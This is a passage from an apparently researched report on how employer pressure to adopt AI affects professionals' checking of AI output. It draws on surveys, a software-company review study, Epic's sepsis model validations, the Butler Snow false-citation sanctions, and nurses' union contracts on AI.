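The most direct form of pressure is a usage mandate, an employer's requirement or target for how much staff use AI. Shopify expects all its staff to use AI effectively, and Coinbase has fired engineers for not taking up AI coding tools, according to He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In 2025 the British law firm Shoosmiths offered its staff £1 million in extra bonuses if they collectively sent Microsoft's Copilot a million prompts within a year. Such a target rewards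 use regardless of quality, and gives a solicitor no credit for spending an hour checking the cases that Copilot cited instead of sending more prompts.

Appraisals put the pressure on individual staff. If an employer logs each time a nurse overrules an alert, and she has to justify overruling alerts but not accepting them, accepting them becomes easier. Penda Health's "left in red" rate carried this risk, because a clinician could improve it by accepting a wrong alert.

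Higher output targets take away the time for checking. Suppose an AI scribe saves a doctor 40 minutes of typing a day, and she needs 25 of them to read its notes properly. If the clinic adds two 20-minute appointments to her day, she has no time left to read the notes. Staffing cuts justified by AI also take away checking time from the staff who remain, and may remove the colleague who would have done a second check.

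Clients can cause a similar shortage of time for review by demanding lower fees. The American Bar Association lets lawyers charge for reviewing an AI draft, but a client who knows that software wrote it in minutes may not want to pay for hours of review. The client usually can't tell whether anyone looked up the cases cited in the draft.

### What workers and professionals report

Three surveys from early 2026 cover parts of the pressure to adopt AI. SHRM, an American association for human resources staff, published *Navigating AI in the Workplace*. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports a Gallup poll. Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026) covers law, tax, audit and related fields.

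| Survey | Who answered | When | What it asked about | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHRM | 5,875 US workers | March–April 2026 | Pressure to use AI, workload, time spent fixing output | AI credentials for human resources staff |
| Gallup, reported by Kemp | 23,717 US employees | February 2026 | How often people use AI, staffing changes, productivity | Workplace research and advice |
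| Thomson Reuters | 1,816 professionals in 62 countries | March–April 2026 | Use, client expectations, fears for professional judgement | CoCounsel, an AI assistant for professionals |

In SHRM's survey, 45% of entry-level and early-career workers reported pressure to use AI, a higher share than at any later career stage. Workers said the pressure came from senior leaders (38%), direct managers (36%) and themselves (37%). Someone who reports pressure may therefore be worried about her career without being under any mandate to use AI. Only 15% of workers said their employer used negative consequences to encourage adoption, which suggests that Coinbase's approach is unusual.

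Higher targets seem to affect senior people more. Seventy per cent of directors and executives said AI tools had raised performance expectations, compared with 55% of managers and 35% of staff who manage nobody. This would be a problem in a firm where juniors draft with AI and partners review the drafts, because the juniors would feel pushed to use the tool and the partners would have more to get through. The least experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were the easiest to mislead. SHRM's figures don't show whether anyone checked less as a result of the higher expectations.

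AI users told SHRM that they saved about six hours a week and spent about four fixing what AI produced. Those who manage nobody reported saving four hours and spending three. SHRM treats the difference as the net gain, which would leave these workers one hour better off. A manager who heard "four hours saved" and assigned four more hours of work would leave them no time for corrections. But these are estimates from memory, and some respondents may have already subtracted the time they spend on fixing, since the question as SHRM prints it includes no instruction on whether to do so.

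The evidence on staffing cuts is weaker. Among workers whose organisation had restructured in the previous 18 months, 45% said their employer had directly attributed the change to AI. SHRM suggests that employers may sometimes blame AI for cuts they make for economic reasons. In Gallup's poll, 33% of employees at AI-adopting organisations with at least 10,000 staff reported reductions, against 23% at organisations of that size that had not adopted AI. AI did not necessarily cause the difference, because a company that needs to save money may both cut jobs and buy AI. Across employers of all sizes, AI adopters were also more likely to be hiring.

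Survey estimates of how many people use AI also vary, largely because the surveys cover different groups and measure different amounts of use. Kemp reports that half of American employees use AI in their job, but this includes people who use it a few times a year. Only 28% use it at least a few times a week, compared with 74% of the professionals in Thomson Reuters' survey.

Thomson Reuters found strong pressure from clients on law firms to use AI to improve quality. Of the corporate clients surveyed, 78% called such use very important or essential, but only 6% said that most or all of the firms they hire were using AI this way. About a third had reconsidered their relationship with firms they saw as falling behind, or planned to within a year. Thomson Reuters sells AI to law firms, so it benefits from this message. Pressure to improve quality is compatible with careful checking, since clients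 who want better work have reason to pay for checking. Demands for lower fees would be harder to reconcile with it, but the survey did not measure how common they are.

Nearly half of the professionals (48%) feared that AI would harm the development of independent judgement. The question was about how people learn, so it doesn't measure how well anyone checks AI output today. Lawyers expected juniors to take 1.7 years longer to develop trusted judgement, while tax professionals expected them to take a year less. These are guesses, but the lawyers' guess matches Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators.

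Thirty-four percent admitted using AI tools that their organisation had not approved. Staff who are under pressure to use AI but have no good approved tool may turn to one that their firm doesn't know about and so can't test. Thomson Reuters itself advises leaders to measure changes in how people work instead of adoption rates, which is an argument against targets like Shoosmiths'.

These surveys contain little about teachers, who face pressure that varies more from place to place. New Zealand's education minister wants automated marking by 2028, whereas the school districts of New York and Los Angeles, two of the largest in the United States, introduced general restrictions on AI in autumn 2026, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026). A teacher in a restricted district may face no pressure to use AI but still turn to a chatbot because she has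 too many essays to mark.

### Nurses who hesitate to overrule software

In August 2026 the market research firm Black Book polled 202 American hospital nurses. Only 38% felt safe overriding AI, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* (2026). About half (51%) said managers used data from AI systems in performance reviews or coaching, and 57% had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, so overruling the software is visible to managers and takes time.

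The survey had only 202 respondents, so even with a random sample the margin of error on the 38% would be about seven percentage points. TechTarget does not say how Black Book chose the nurses, what the question was, or what other answers were possible. The remaining 62% may include nurses who weren't sure, or who had never needed to overrule anything.

A third of the nurses said they were less willing to report a near miss, a mistake that could have harmed a patient but didn't. This may be the most serious result, because a hospital that doesn't hear about near misses can't find out which of its tools are causing them. About half used workarounds to reduce alerts, which is harder to interpret. Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* describes monitoring software that sometimes reports a bowel movement as an emergency. Silencing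 such alerts may help a nurse focus on real emergencies, but it could also cause her to miss one.

Nurses who feel free to overrule software will sometimes be wrong. In the Kenyan trial, most of the red alerts gave good advice, and the officers often failed to follow it. But a hospital can't assume that its own tools are as good. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that hospitals across the United States adopted a program from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and that later evaluations found it much less accurate than advertised. Epic says that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with the program, and that a second version performs better. Nurses using the first version needed to be able to disagree with it without fearing for their appraisals.

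In a 2024 union survey reported by Advisory Board (2024), 40% of nurses at facilities that used software to predict patients' outcomes, complications and discharge needs said they could not change its scores to reflect their own judgement.

In *AI Comes for Nursing*, written for the AI Now Institute, an American policy research centre that campaigns on the power of technology companies, Wells and Park (2026) argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools and don't tell them who is responsible for the tools' errors. El Financiero reports that they held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states between April and June, then a workshop with about 60 nurses in September. All the nurses belonged to National Nurses United, which opposes AI more firmly than most American unions do, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI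 in Hospitals*. AI Now calls its health research "action-oriented" in *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio*.

Wells and Park acknowledge that they can't tell how common the nurses' experiences are, but their study describes problems that employers and regulators could look for. One involves Timpani, a scheduling program that the hospital chain HCA developed with the software company Palantir and uses in more than 130 hospitals. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri, whom the researchers call Luke, said that nobody at his facility could change the schedules. A team in Nashville controlled them, and staff could reach that team only through the app.

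HCA replied that nursing leaders at its hospitals can change or override schedules when patients need it, and that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union are not a reasonable measure of the tool. Both accounts could be accurate if managers can override schedules but Luke doesn't know it, or if they seldom do. In either case, HCA could say the system has human oversight even though nurses on the ward have no way to get a schedule corrected.

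The same union surveyed 256 nurses who use Timpani and concluded that the tool makes understaffed shifts more likely, according to WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026). Palantir has called the union's claims baseless and says its software gets patients into beds sooner and prevents deaths. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reported the union's plans the day before it protested on 2 December 2026. Contract talks were beginning at 18 HCA facilities at the time, so both sides had reasons to put their case strongly. Staffing records from before and after Timpani arrived would be better evidence than either side's statements. At Montefiore in New York, 12 nurses who lost their jobs also blame an AI tool, but the hospital denies that it was the cause, according to Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026).

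Seven current and former nurses who answer advice calls at Kaiser Permanente told reporters that managers routinely criticise them, or call them into meetings, if they spend more than 15 minutes with a patient (The Markup, *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare*, 2026). They said that call length counts towards a monthly performance score, and that AI has rated their empathy and tone of voice. One nurse wanted to comfort a woman who had just learned that she was dying, but kept the call short because she feared a reprimand.

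Kaiser says that it does not use average call time to assess staff, and that people review whatever its call-centre tools produce. Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, a nurse and union steward, said she had attended meetings where managers found that a colleague's only fault was staying on the line too long, but she had not seen anyone lose their job over it. Her union was about to negotiate a new contract. These nurses weren't checking AI output, but a time limit on calls would put similar pressure on a nurse who had to read an AI summary before giving advice.

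Testimony like this is good evidence of what people fear. A nurse who believes her manager will punish her for overruling software may stop overruling it, even if the manager would never punish her. But self-reports can't show how many errors reached patients. People who check less may not notice, or may not admit it to a researcher, and those who feel most rushed may still be checking well. To link pressure to safety, researchers need records of what people checked before and after the pressure rose.

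### Measured evidence from programmers

Software companies keep records of this kind. Programmers submit changes to a product's code as "pull requests", which a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product. The system logs who reviewed each request and what the reviewer wrote.

A study by He and colleagues examined a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests merged into the product per engineer. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company gave them data but took no part in the analysis.

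| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The company reached its target, but reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without a comment. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from about 11% to about 32%, so their number grew about ninefold.

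The decline in human review did not visibly lower quality. The company merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or many of the human reviews may never have caught much.

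These measures could also miss harm. A high merge rate means little if reviewers approve changes more readily. Reversals, like court sanctions, reflect only the errors that somebody noticed, so they leave out undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to maintain in three years. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

The study also does not show that the mandate itself reduced checking. Output barely changed when the officer announced the mandate. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and kept rising over months of use. A company with equally enthusiastic programmers but no mandate might also have run short of reviewers, but the researchers could not make that comparison. The company they studied was also unusually favourable to AI and did not limit staff spending on the tools.

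A broader study, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), found a similar pattern in code projects, including public ones, from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, a rate that stayed steady from early 2024. The rate for those that did was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Among the most automated contributors, whom the researchers call "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. However, this group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written code, so AI can't explain the whole difference.

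The flat reversal rate may be less reassuring for doctors, lawyers and teachers than for programmers, who can test code automatically and undo many mistakes in minutes. A lawyer can withdraw a false citation, but the judge may already have read it, and a patient may have taken the wrong drug before anyone corrects the note. The finding about reviewers probably applies outside programming too, since a hospital can also double the number of drafts much faster than it can train people to read them.

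### The case for pushing adoption

Employers have good reasons to want staff to use AI. Administrative work takes nurses away from patients, and McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* reports that Mercy Health cut the time its nurses spend on end-of-shift notes by 83%. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, and a time saving doesn't show that the notes were accurate. But frontline nurses led the project, and if the notes were as good as before, both patients and the hospital benefited.

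In many places the alternative to AI is less care, or none. The clinical officers in Kenya, for example, often had no senior colleague to ask. If a hospital has tested a tool on its own patients and found that it catches illnesses its doctors miss, letting each doctor decide whether to use it means some patients get worse care because of their doctor's habits. A professional who ignores such a tool could face a negligence claim. Michelle Collins, the dean of a nursing school in New Orleans, told the Indianapolis Business Journal that it would be "foolish to turn our back on this completely", since people make mistakes too.

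Voluntary uptake is also uneven. The English primary teachers who could use Aila used it for only about 7% of their lessons. In Thomson Reuters' survey, 18% of professionals with access to specialist AI tools were not using them. Some may have tried a tool and sensibly rejected it, but others may have given up too early. The programmers took about nine months of using AI to double their output, so an employer might reasonably ask staff to keep trying even if the first week is disappointing.

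Nurses, though, seem to need little persuading to use AI. HLTH's *Incredible Health Report Highlights AI Adoption Gap Among Nurses and Healthcare Employers* (2026) describes a survey of 2,240 nurses by the hiring company Incredible Health, in which regular use of AI had risen from about 15% to 44% in a year, while only 8% said their employer had communicated a clear AI strategy. Almost half of those using AI reported saving little or no time, according to Incredible Health's *Annual State of Nursing Report* (2026). In another survey, *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, 60% of nurses with some exposure to AI at work said their employer had not trained them adequately. Training would help these nurses more than a usage target would.

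Black Book Research's *Nurses Week Report* (2026), based on a survey of 118 nurse managers, found support for AI documentation if it cuts duplicate charting, leaves nurses in control and does not shift legal risk onto them. An employer can meet the first condition by buying a good tool, but the other two depend on how the employer treats a nurse who rejects the tool's draft.

Employers can also set targets that don't reward carelessness. He and colleagues recommend that companies set goals for how much human review takes place and how thorough it is, alongside any goal for output, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without review. For a clinic, this would mean deciding how many notes a doctor can read properly in a day before deciding how many patients she should see.

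## How hospitals, law firms and schools support oversight

Employers control most of what a professional needs in order to check AI output properly. Hospitals may have the most developed procedures for providing it, because they already had committees that decide which drugs and devices staff may use.

### One tool's path through a hospital

An emergency department might want software that warns staff when a patient is developing sepsis. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, explains why in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026). A patient's heart rate might rise over six hours from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125, with only the last reading setting off an alarm. A model could detect the trend earlier and combine it with the nurse's notes and the patient's history.

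The department's proposal should state which patients the software is for, who will respond to its alerts and what other work they will give up to do so. The process goes wrong when it starts with a product that an executive already wants to buy. Goettl worries that hospitals give nurses tools that add to their work without solving their problem.

A committee then reviews the proposal. It needs a clinician who does the work that the tool will change. Goettl wants to involve both an informatics nurse, who can explain how an alert moves through the record system, and a triage nurse, who knows what happens when the alert arrives while she is assessing somebody. He adds that some AI companies employ doctors but no nurses, so the committee may be the first place where a nurse can object to the design.

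If the committee is interested, the hospital runs the software silently on its own patients and compares the alerts with the patients who turned out to have sepsis. The results of this local validation should determine how the hospital limits the software's use. For example, it might not use the software for children if the test included too few of them. A named executive then signs to confirm that the evidence is good enough, so that the committee and the IT department don't each leave the testing to the other.

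Staff need training before the launch, including practice on cases where the software is wrong. They may also have to change other parts of their work. Goettl says that when hospitals put AI microphones in patients' rooms, nurses have to learn to describe aloud what they are doing.

After the launch, the hospital should count alerts, missed cases and overrides, and repeat the validation whenever the vendor updates the software. Nurses need a way to report faults without being penalized. Somebody on duty at night must be able to switch the software off, and staff must still know how to work without it.

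The table gives one reasonable division of authority, with the evidence that each step helps.

| Step | Who should be able to stop the tool | Evidence that the step helps |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Head of the department | Judgment |
| Committee review | The committee, before the hospital signs a contract | Judgment |
| Local validation | The committee | Studies have exposed inaccurate tools, but few have measured the effect on patients |
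| Limits on use | The committee; a clinician for her own patient | Judgment |
| Named sign-off | The executive who signs | Judgment |
| Training | The department's managers, by delaying the launch | Mixed: trained doctors in Lahore still followed bad advice, but clinicians at Penda acted on more alerts after coaching |
| Monitoring | The patient safety officer | Penda's coaching used monitoring data, but no study has isolated its effect |
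| Fault reporting | The safety officer, after a report from staff | Judgment |
| Withdrawal | A named person on call; the committee for permanent removal | Individual cases |

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated a sepsis alert made by Epic, the records company, in April 2020. The Covid-19 pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and the software was producing spurious alerts. The software had not changed, so a hospital that rechecked it only after updates would have missed the problem.

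### What local testing found in Epic's sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals were using Epic's sepsis prediction model before researchers published a large independent test of it. Wong and colleagues (2021) reported such a test at Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

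One measure of such a model is how often it gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would get 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but Wong and colleagues found 63%. At the alert threshold they used, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and raised a false alarm in 17% of hospital stays without sepsis.

For every 1,000 stays, that means about 66 cases of sepsis, of which the model catches 22 and misses 44. It also raises 159 false alarms, so a nurse who responds to an alert finds sepsis about one time in eight. Some of the correct alerts were of little use because doctors had already started treatment. The model identified only 183 patients, or 7% of those with sepsis, who had not received antibiotics in time.

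The same software can be more or less useful depending on the patients. If sepsis occurred in 200 of every 1,000 stays and the other rates stayed the same, 66 of 202 alerts would be correct, or about one in three. The other rates usually change too, because hospitals differ in how they record information and when they order tests. A hospital therefore can't predict from a vendor's average how many false alarms its own nurses will get.

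*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), a later study at Michigan, found a more basic problem. Epic's model scored 87% on the same measure when predictions from throughout a patient's stay were counted, but 62% when only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted, and 53% when only those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture were counted. The model may have been picking up signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis. A hospital that tests a warning system therefore has to check whether the warnings come early enough to give staff new information.

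Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022. That October, the health news site STAT reported that the company had adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis begins and now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use. This should make the model fit local patients better, but the hospital still has to test it on patients whose records weren't in the training data.

Some evidence suggests that a well-tested sepsis tool can save lives. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina et al., 2024) evaluated a different model, built at the University of California San Diego. After two emergency departments introduced it, the in-hospital death rate among patients with sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower than the researchers estimated it would have been without the model. The study compared periods before and after the launch,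 so other improvements in care may have contributed. It also evaluated the tool in combination with the way staff used it, and can't show how much of any benefit depended on the local testing.

### How many hospitals test their tools

Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, mostly from the company that supplied their records system. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

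The US health department's technology office found higher figures for 2024, in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*. That year, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 82% said they evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% said they evaluated it after it was in use. The two analyses may have differed in how they counted hospitals that test only some of their models, so the real improvement could be smaller. Hospitals also reported on themselves, and "evaluated" could mean anything from running a year-long silent trial to reading the vendor's spreadsheet.

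Testing for bias is particularly hard for a small hospital. Suppose it treats 200 patients with sepsis a year, 20 of them from a minority group, and the software catches 12 of those 20. The catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%, so the hospital could not tell whether the software works as well for this group as for everyone else. Several hospitals could find out by pooling their results, but somebody would have to organise this.

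The Joint Commission, which accredits more than 22,000 American healthcare organisations, has begun to encourage this kind of work. In September 2025 it published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others. The guidance asks hospitals to:

- set up a formal structure for governing AI, with people who have the right expertise;
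- protect patients' privacy and tell them about AI where appropriate;
- secure the data and limit what vendors may do with it;
- monitor each tool's quality, with more effort for riskier ones;
- report safety problems confidentially, so that other hospitals can learn from them;
- assess risk and bias, including whether the vendor tested the tool on similar patients;
- train staff on each tool's uses and limits.

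The guidance is voluntary, so hospitals that ignore it do not lose their accreditation. It also lets hospitals decide how accurate a tool must be. The confidential reporting could help most, because a single hospital may see a rare fault only once and treat it as a one-off. No study has yet compared patients' outcomes between hospitals that follow the guidance and those that don't.

### Approved tools and citation checks in law firms

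Law firms usually begin oversight with a list of approved tools. Before adding a tool, the firm checks whether the supplier can keep or train on clients' data, and decides which tasks lawyers may use it for. In *The AI Accountability Reckoning*, Gan describes firms that keep "tool cards" recording what each system can and cannot do. According to Gan, 80% of the hundred highest-earning American firms have an AI governance board.

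A law firm's list of approved AI tools protects confidentiality better than accuracy. Approved research tools can hallucinate too, and a lawyer can open an unapproved chatbot on her phone. Accuracy depends more on checking every citation before filing. Supervising partners have to make sure this happens, including for citations they added themselves.

Butler Snow, a large American firm, had rules but no such check when it submitted two false filings in May 2025. It was defending Alabama's former prisons commissioner against a prisoner's lawsuit. Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama described what happened in her sanctions order, *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025).

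William Cranford, one of the firm's lawyers, drafted two motions about the exchange of evidence. Matthew Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two points and added five false citations without looking any up. Cranford then checked the edits for grammar and typing errors, but not the citations, because he did not normally check those a supervisor had added. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, did not read the first motion. He scanned the second on a Sunday night and approved it within about 15 minutes, assuming Reeves had reviewed it properly. The prisoner's lawyers noticed the false citations within days.

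In June 2023 the firm had emailed all its lawyers to warn that a language model's output could look perfectly researched and be "wholly inaccurate". From then on, lawyers needed written permission from their practice group leader to use such tools for research, and had to check the results by traditional methods. In January 2025 the firm gave them an approved research tool and again told them to verify everything. Several of its lawyers had published articles on the danger. Reeves admitted that he knew the policy and had broken it.

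Manasco publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. They also had to send her order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their current cases. She thought fines were too weak, since so many lawyers had filed false citations despite them. The firm had earned more than $40 million from the client since 2020, according to *When AI Policies Fail* (Artigliere, 2025), a commentary by a retired judge, so a fine of a few thousand dollars would have meant little to it.

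She released the firm without sanction, finding that it had "acted reasonably" to prevent the misconduct. Gan attributes this decision to the firm's AI committee, policies and verification protocols. According to the order, however, the committee was still drafting a full policy, and the firm promised pre-filing checks of every citation only after Manasco had demanded an explanation.

A gap in the court rules also helped the firm. Under Rule 11, a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. But Rule 11 does not cover motions about the exchange of evidence, and both motions in this case were of that kind. Manasco had to rely on the court's inherent power, which requires bad faith or its equivalent, and she found no evidence of either in the firm's own conduct. A firm with identical policies might therefore be sanctioned if the false citations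 appeared in an ordinary brief.

### Whether the policies prevent errors

Butler Snow's policy helped protect the firm, but it didn't stop the false citations. The policy relied on lawyers to ask permission, and Lunsford said he had never received a request to use ChatGPT. Either nobody in his group wanted to use it for research in almost two years, or people used it without asking. A firm that expected its policy to control how lawyers used ChatGPT would have tried to find out which.

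After the hearing, Butler Snow paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings by the lawyers whose names were on the motions. Twenty-eight lawyers did the check and found no more invented citations. The five known false citations therefore amounted to about one in 480, although nobody knows how many of the filings involved AI. A random check of 100 citations would have had about an 81% chance of missing all five, but anyone who looked up the citations that Reeves added would have found the problem in minutes. Firms therefore need to check each filing before it goes out rather than rely on occasional audits.

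Sullivan & Cromwell, a well-known New York firm, had stricter rules but still filed false citations in a bankruptcy case in April 2026. Its lawyers had to complete training that taught them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its office manual required independent checks of all AI output, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*. The lawyers did not follow these rules, and the firm's ordinary citation checks also failed. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the firm apologised ten days after the filing and was considering further changes to its training and review.

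These cases can't show that policies are useless, because nobody hears about the false citations that a policy prevented. To measure a policy's effect, firms would have to publish how many errors their checks catch, or introduce a new check in some offices before others and compare the results. Until then, the value of a policy is a matter of judgment. A rule that tells lawyers to verify their work adds little, since they already have that duty. A system that blocks a document's release until a second person has recorded opening every cited case seems much more likely to work. The Illinois firm that paid a $50,000 fine had several reviewers, but none was responsible for opening every cited case.

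### Policies in schools and universities

Surveys disagree about how many American schools have an AI policy, partly because they ask different people. In *AI Use in Schools Is Quickly Increasing but Guidance Lags Behind* (2025), the research organisation RAND found that 45% of principals said their school or district had a policy or guidance on AI, while only 34% of teachers reported a policy on AI and academic integrity. In a Gallup survey for the Walton Family Foundation the same year, 19% of teachers said their school had an AI policy. Some schools may have a policy that their teachers have never seen, which would give those teachers little help with marking.

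Training has spread faster. RAND found that 48% of districts had trained teachers on AI by autumn 2024, up from 23% a year earlier. The figure was 67% in low-poverty districts and 39% in high-poverty ones. Some governments now require schools to have AI policies. Ohio gave every public school district until July 2026 to adopt one. In a 2025 UNESCO survey on universities, with about 400 respondents in 90 countries, 19% reported a formal policy and 42% reported that one was being developed.

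A useful policy should name the assessments that teachers may use AI to mark, and require teachers to read the work and record their own mark before they see the software's. It should let pupils ask for a new mark from someone who hasn't seen either mark. It should also rule out punishing pupils for suspected cheating based on an AI detector alone.

England's Department for Education recommends keeping personal information out of generative AI tools. Removing a pupil's name from an essay may not be enough if she has written about her family. It is safer for a school to approve specific tools, and to check whether the supplier keeps pupils' work or uses it to train AI, than to expect each teacher to read the terms.

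Teachers also need explicit authority to change a mark or stop using the software without a manager's approval. When a teacher's mark differs greatly from the software's, the school should find out which mark was right, rather than simply count how often each teacher disagrees.

Schools can also do local validation. Staff and software at Wensleydale School mark the same mock exams, so the school can compare the marks to see in which subjects and grade ranges the software is reliable. It could then let teachers check some papers less closely. This is a better use of the extra work than continuing to mark everything twice.

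There is little evidence that any of these rules improve marking or learning. In the Gallup survey, teachers in schools with an AI policy reported saving 26% more time with AI than teachers in schools without one. But better-organised schools may be more likely both to write a policy and to choose good tools. The survey also did not measure whether the teachers' work was accurate.

### What nurses won in their contracts

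The employer usually controls committees and policies, and can change or ignore them. A collective agreement is harder to ignore because the union can enforce it, normally by filing a grievance and, if that fails, going to an arbitrator.

AI was one of the issues in the New York nurses' strike that began on 12 January 2026 and involved about 15,000 nurses. About 10,500 nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai ratified three-year contracts on 11 February (Fortune, 2026). Their union, the New York State Nurses Association, announced that all the contracts included, for the first time, safeguards against AI (NYSNA). The union did not explain in its announcement what the safeguards required the hospitals to do.

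When Marilyn Shuler and 11 other nurses at Montefiore returned to work after a strike, they had to use software from a company called Datavant. They worked in utilization review, which means reading patients' records and showing insurers that treatment was necessary. Truthdig reports that they thought the software was meant to clear the backlog from the strike, but managers told them to keep using it afterwards. On 28 May the hospital told all 12 in a letter that it would eliminate their positions in 45 days. The letter, quoted in Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*, promised to look for other suitable jobs for them.

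The union says AI replaced 12 nurses at Montefiore. Thubron reports in *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* that Shaiju Kalathil, a Montefiore nurse on the union's executive committee, called the layoffs a violation of the new contract. Shuler writes in the Bronx Times article *Montefiore just replaced nurses with AI, that's not good for patients* that two doctors and the software took over the work. She argues that the software will drop complicated appeals that an experienced nurse would have won.

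Montefiore calls the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading". It describes Datavant's software as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork, and denies that the software replaced the nurses. It has not said whether the program uses AI, although Datavant calls its product an AI platform on its website. The World Socialist Web Site's *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026), which is hostile to the hospital and the union's leaders, adds that Montefiore would not say who would do the nurses' work.

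The same article concludes that the contract contained no meaningful protection, but the layoffs alone don't show this, because an employer can break a strong clause. Whether the contract offered protection depends on its wording and on how an arbitrator would read it. The word "nonclinical" could matter a great deal. If the safeguards cover only clinical AI, the hospital can argue that they don't apply to insurance paperwork. The nurses can reply that deciding whether a patient needs another week in hospital takes clinical judgment.

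The layoffs also affect oversight. If Shuler is right that two doctors replaced 12 nurses, each doctor has six times as many cases as each nurse had, unless the software handles some cases without review. Nobody has published how many appeals Montefiore won before and after the change, which would be the best test of both sides' claims.

Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a contract on 26 October 2026, after voting to authorise a strike. It covers about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners until October 2029. Goldstein's *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (2026) reports that it includes the hospital's first agreement on AI, meant to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment. *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2026) describes it as one of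 several recent labour contracts that reflect healthcare workers' concern about AI in medical decisions. The hospital's owner said it was pleased with the contract, but mentioned only wages and benefits.

Protecting staffing and judgment together makes sense, since a nurse who is allowed to overrule software still needs time to examine the patient. The contract is too new to have produced results. The parties could track staffing, overrides and patient harm from the start to learn whether it works.

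### A legal right to overrule software

American law gives clinicians only partial protection when they overrule AI. Since January 2025, California has barred insurers from using AI alone to deny care as medically unnecessary, and a doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision. This protects patients from automatic denials but does not help a hospital nurse who disagrees with a risk score.

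Whistleblower laws help in some cases. California forbids hospitals to retaliate against staff who complain about the quality of care, and a nurse who reports a dangerous alert could rely on this. It is less clear that the law would protect her if she ignored the alert without reporting it and her manager marked her down. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to let the people overseeing them disregard the output, but it does not explicitly protect employees who do so from retaliation by their employers.

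A contract can be more precise. It could say that a nurse may depart from the software's advice when her assessment of the patient supports it, that she need not write more to reject an alert than to accept one, and that managers may not discipline her for a reasonable decision that turns out to be wrong. It should still let colleagues review her decisions, because clinicians often overrule good advice, as the officers in Kenya did. The hospital could use what it learns to retrain her or correct the software, depending on which was wrong.

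## How domain experts shape the models

A hospital committee can reject a tool or limit its use, but by then a company has decided how the underlying model behaves. Doctors, lawyers and teachers who work with that company can influence the decision in five main ways.

| What the expert does | Example | What the developer does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Writes example answers | A psychologist writes an ideal reply to someone in distress | Trains the model to imitate it |
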